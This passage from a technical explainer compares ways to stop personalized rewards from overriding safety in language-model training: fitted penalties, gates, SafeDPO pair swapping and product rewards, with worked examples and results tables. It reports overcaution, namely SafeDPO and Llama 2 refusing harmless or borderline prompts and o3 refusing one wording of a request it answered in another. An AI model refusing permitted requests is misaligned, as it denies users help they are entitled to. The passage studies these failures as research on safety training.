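Mu and colleagues check the fit before they train the language model. On held-out prompts, they count how often another response outscores the ideal one. With their largest grading model, this error rate was 0.3% for requests that call for a plain refusal and 1.5% for requests the model should answer. With the smallest grading model, the rates were 5% and 33%. A developer could run the same check on personal rewards to find overrides before they affect users.

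Human evaluators then judged the trained models on 70 requests that a model should refuse and 283 that it should answer. The F1 score in the table is the harmonic mean of the other two columns.

| Training | Responses without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety data added | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Fitted safety reward added | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

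The lead over helpfulness data alone is small, given standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8 points. The difference is much clearer on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, where an automated check found no unsafe content in 69% of responses from the helpfulness-only model, compared with 96% for the fitted reward and nearly 100% for human safety data.

Fitting itself made less difference. In tests with a smaller model, two sets of weights chosen by hand, one ten times as large as the other, gave F1 scores of 93.1 and 92.9, compared with 94.1 for fitted weights. The hand-set weights led to more refusals of harmless requests.

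The method also raised the F1 score with other reward models, from 85.7 to 93.9 with one that included human safety data and from 87.7 to 94.2 with one trained on outdated safety data. This is some evidence that a developer can fit a penalty to different rewards, although none of these rewards represented a single user.

### Refitting for every user

In the diet example, the only feature is the harm cost, and its weight is −λ. For the user with a gap of 12, the moderate diet leads by λ − 12, so the hinge loss reaches zero at λ = 13. For the users with gaps of 1 and 4, it reaches zero at λ = 2 and λ = 5. With λ = 13 and β = 1, the optimized model recommends the crash diet to the user with the gap of 12 about 0.4% of the time.

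A weight of 13 would work for all three users, but a new user with a gap of 20 would need a weight of 21. So the developer has to refit the weight for each user, and again whenever new answers change that user's reward.

Mu and colleagues fitted their weights in a couple of minutes on an ordinary laptop. They had 6,700 prompts with four responses each, but about 300 prompts per category were enough for a low error rate. The responses and their harm scores are the same for everyone, so each refit only needs the user's personal rewards for about 1,200 responses per category. If all users share a set of base rewards, the developer can store the base scores and compute each user's rewards as weighted sums. If each user has a separate reward model, the developer has to run that model on all the responses for every refit.

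Fitting the weight also removes the benefit of exaggerating a preference. If a user raises a reward gap from 1.4 to 5.2 by always picking the harmful response, the fitted weight rises from 2.4 to 6.2.

However, the fit only accounts for reward gaps that appear in the examples. If a user's gaps in those examples are at most 3, a weight of 4 brings the loss to zero. If the language model later writes an unusually blunt and harmful response with a gap of 12, the penalty is far too small to outweigh it.

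The hinge loss is also an average, so minimizing it can leave an override in place. Suppose the examples include the crash diet pair, with a gap of 12, and three pairs in which the harm model wrongly gives the better response a harm score of 0.364. In those three pairs, the better response leads by 2 points in personal reward, so it keeps the required lead of 1 only if λ is at most about 2.7. Above that, each extra point of λ reduces the loss on the crash diet pair by 1 but adds 3 × 0.364, or about 1.1, on the other three. The best fit is therefore about 2.7, and the crash diet still wins by more than 9 points. The error check would reveal this, but the developer would then need a better harm model or a different kind of rule to fix it.

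### Gates

A gate lets the personal reward count only if the response passes a harm test. With a threshold t and a fixed low score F for failures, the total is

total_u(x, y) = r_u(x, y) if c(x, y) ≤ t, and F otherwise

The size of the personal reward for a failed response no longer matters. With t = 0.5, the crash diet scores F for all three users, even if their rewards are multiplied by twelve. In best-of-n, the developer discards failed candidates, then picks the remaining one with the highest personal reward. For training, F must also be lower than the rewards of the safe responses.

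Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes an early gate of this kind, with one helpfulness model and one safety model shared by all users. The developers tagged prompts that might draw out unsafe responses. The reward was

- the safety score, if the prompt was tagged or the response's safety score was below 0.15;
- the helpfulness score, otherwise.

They then converted the scores to log-odds and rescaled them for stability. If the safety model catches an unsafe response, being helpful doesn't raise that response's reward. Unlike a fixed F, the safety score still ranks the failing responses, so training can favor the less unsafe ones even when every response fails.

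But the formula does not guarantee that safe responses score higher. On an untagged prompt, an unsafe response with a safety score of 0.14 scores −1.8 in log-odds, while a safe response with a helpfulness score of 0.05 scores −2.9. If a personal reward replaced the helpfulness score, an unsafe response could still win when the user strongly disliked the safe one. This cannot happen on tagged prompts, but there the user's preferences would not affect even the ranking of safe responses.

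Giving failures a low enough score solves this. In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), an unsafe response gets −1, a safe one 1.25, and a safe and friendly one 2.5. If a personal reward between 0 and 1.25 replaced the friendliness bonus, every safe response would score at least 2.25 points higher than every unsafe one. *AlphaAlign* (2025) likewise avoids negative rewards for safe answers of lower quality, because such rewards could interfere with the safety signal.

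#### Conditioned rewards

Liu and colleagues, whose GDPO method normalizes each reward separately, also tested a general form of the gate. They make one reward r_k conditional on another, r_l:

r_k counts in full if r_l ≥ t, and is replaced by 0 otherwise

For personalization, r_k would be the personal reward and r_l a safety score. Zero is a low enough score only if personal rewards are never negative. The sigmoid ensures this, but raw rewards can be negative.

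In their mathematics experiment, the reward for staying under a length limit counted only when the answer was correct, so correctness had the role that harmlessness has here. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on problems from a mathematics competition.

| Method | Length reward | Correct answers | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Unconditional | 50.2% | 2.1% |
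| GRPO | Only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO | Unconditional | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO | Only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The gate made the model give up some brevity for correctness. Lowering the weight on length had a weaker effect with both methods. With the gate in place, lowering the weight also steadily increased the share of long answers, which it had not done without the gate.

Accuracy did not improve on an easier set of problems, where it stayed at 93.9% with GDPO and fell from 94.1% to 93.2% with GRPO. These experiments show that a gate can enforce a priority that weights fail to enforce, but none of the experiments measured harm.

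### An infinite penalty

Researchers have also studied letting the penalty for an unsafe response grow without limit. In the formula for the best policy, a response with a total reward of −∞ has a probability of zero, since e^(−∞) = 0. The policy then chooses among safe responses by personal reward, as it would with a perfect gate.

No one can train a network on a reward of −∞, so Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, change the data instead. They start with pairs in which someone has picked the more helpful response and each response has a label, safe or unsafe. They treat the pairs as follows:

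- If the chosen response is safe, they keep the pair.
- If the chosen response is unsafe and the other is safe, they swap the two.
- If both are unsafe, they drop the pair.

They then train the language model on the new pairs with DPO. An optional margin pushes safe and unsafe responses further apart.

If swapping were applied to one person's choices, the strength of a harmful preference would not matter. A user who picked the crash diet over the moderate diet a hundred times would supply a hundred examples of choosing the moderate diet.

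#### When the penalty matches a strict ban

The problem that Kim and colleagues want to solve is to maximize reward, minus the KL term, using only policies that never produce an unsafe response. They prove that the best policy under a finite penalty C approaches this solution as C grows. The proof requires that the reference policy gives safe responses a total probability of at least δ on every prompt, and that all rewards lie between r_min and r_max. To keep the probability of unsafe responses at or below ε, it is enough that

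C ≥ (r_max − r_min) + β · ln((1 − δ)/δ) + β · ln((1 − ε)/ε)

In the diet example with a gap of 12, δ is 0.99. For ε = 0.001 and β = 1, the formula gives C = 14.3, the same weight as in the earlier calculation. If the reference policy gave the moderate diet only 1% of the time, C would have to be 23.5. Each extra point in the reward range requires another point of penalty. Swapping avoids this because it doesn't compare C with a reward gap.

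*BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) derives a family of training losses, including SafeDPO, from the same objective. For any two responses, the ratio of their probabilities under the best policy depends on the reference policy, the odds that people prefer one response to the other, and the safety penalty. The losses push the model's ratio toward this one. The proof that training reaches the best policy assumes a sufficiently flexible model and data that cover all responses.

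They swap pairs because any C larger than the helpfulness gap would reverse the preference anyway. This reasoning assumes that the gap is bounded, which may not be true for a user who always makes the same choice. The swap still works in that case because it doesn't depend on the size of the gap.

Setting a very large C in the loss does not work. Nguyen and colleagues tried values from 5 to 50 on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. The balance was best at 30, and the share of harmless responses fell when C was 40 or higher. They therefore keep C moderate and imitate a large penalty by swapping and dropping pairs.

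#### Results with shared preferences

Both groups used PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which has about 27,000 labelled training pairs. An automated harm model classified about 97% of responses from a 7-billion-parameter model trained with SafeDPO as harmless, compared with 39% for ordinary DPO on the helpfulness choices. Removing the pairs with an unsafe chosen response, without swapping any, raised the DPO figure only to 50%, so the model needs examples in which the unsafe response loses.

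In a human evaluation, 94.3% of SafeDPO's responses were safe and 49.9% were helpful, almost the same as Safe RLHF's 93.2% and 49.7%. Of the starting model's responses, 87% were helpful but only 43% were safe. Nguyen and colleagues report that their preferred loss beat both SafeDPO and Safe RLHF on helpfulness and harmlessness, with models of 0.5 and 3 billion parameters.

These datasets pool many people's choices, and one person's data would be much sparser. A user who has answered 20 questions may never have seen a harmful response, in which case swapping would change nothing. The developer would then have to add safety examples from other people and hope that the model generalizes from them.

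### What gates cost

With a gate, an error in the harm score can be enough to block a safe response. The border-crossing refusal was mistakenly given a harm score of 0.364. Under an additive penalty, a strong preference could make up for that score, but a gate with a threshold of 0.3 would block the refusal however much the user valued it. How often a gate blocks safe responses depends heavily on the harm model. In Pandit and colleagues' comparison, a gate based on Safe RLHF's harm model would have blocked most of the safe responses, while one based on their own classifier would have blocked only a few.

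Harmful responses that the gate misses can be a worse problem. At the *Llama 2* threshold, the safety model caught only 55% of unsafe responses in Meta's test set, while 11% of the responses it flagged were safe. Suppose a gate misses 45% of crash diets, so that 0.45% of the reference policy's responses are crash diets that pass the gate. For the user with a gap of 12 and β = 1, optimization multiplies the odds of such a response by about 163,000, so the trained model recommends a crash diet more than 99% of the time. If the personal reward first goes through a sigmoid, the gap is at most 1, and the model recommends a crash diet at most about 1.2% of the time. The gate therefore makes the raw reward's scale irrelevant only for the responses it catches, and bounding the reward is still useful for the rest.

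The gate also doesn't restrain responses just below the threshold. With t = 0.5, a response with a harm cost of 0.49 gets its full personal reward, just like one with a cost of 0, so the riskier response would win with a personal reward just 0.01 points higher. An additive penalty with λ = 4 would have taken about 2 points off the riskier response. With the gate, training would tend to push responses toward the threshold whenever the user likes riskier answers.

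Strict rules can also increase refusals of harmless requests. Kim and colleagues tested this with XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill someone in a video game.

| Training method | Harmless prompts refused, fully or partly | Harmless responses to unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness | 0% | 14.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
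| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

SafeDPO eliminated unsafe responses in this test but refused about four times as many harmless requests as Safe RLHF. Kim and colleagues attribute these refusals to the model being cautious in borderline cases under the strict ban. Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up* also pointed to a steep rise in refusals of borderline prompts, so the problem is not limited to SafeDPO. A gate need not cause as many refusals if the language model can write useful answers that pass it, because the personal reward then scores those answers above a refusal the user dislikes.

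### Mild and uncertain harm

Gradual penalties make more sense when harm is mild or hard to judge. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks for the electrical settings to ignite a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The person may be preparing a fireworks display or building a weapon. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered one wording of the question and refused another that asked for the same information. A general answer about safety standards would have been useful to someone preparing a display without giving much help to someone building a weapon.

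For GPT-5, OpenAI replaced rewards for correct refusals with a product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores lie between 0 and 1. A serious violation has a safety score of 0 and gets no reward, while a borderline response loses only part of its reward. A refusal can also get a high helpfulness score if it includes an explanation and a good alternative.

In a controlled comparison with refusal training, human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, against 87% for the old one. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one in 30%. The share of clearly unsafe responses fell by a third. The new training also used different example answers before reinforcement learning, so the product may account for only part of the improvement. The experiment did not compare the product with a strict gate or an additive penalty.

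With a personal reward in place of helpfulness, the product has a useful property. The harmful response wins when

r_u(x, H) · s(x, H) > r_u(x, S) · s(x, S)

where s is the safety score. Multiplying all of a user's rewards by twelve multiplies both sides by twelve, so the order stays the same. The rewards must not be negative, however, and adding a constant to them can change the order. A user who almost completely rejects the safe response can also cause an override. If the personal rewards are 0.98 for the harmful response and 0.02 for the safe one, the harmful response wins even with a safety score of 0.1. Only a safety score of 0 rules it out.

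A developer can instead use a gate for serious harm and an additive penalty below the threshold. Suppose the personal reward goes through a sigmoid, the gate rejects responses with a harm cost above 0.5, and λ is 1 for responses that pass. The totals for passing responses lie between −0.5 and 1, so giving rejected responses a score of −1 ranks them below all the others. A detailed answer about medicine doses with a harm cost of 0.2 still beats a harmless but vague answer if the user's reward for it is more than 0.2 higher. The crash diet, with a harm cost of 1, scores −1 for every user.
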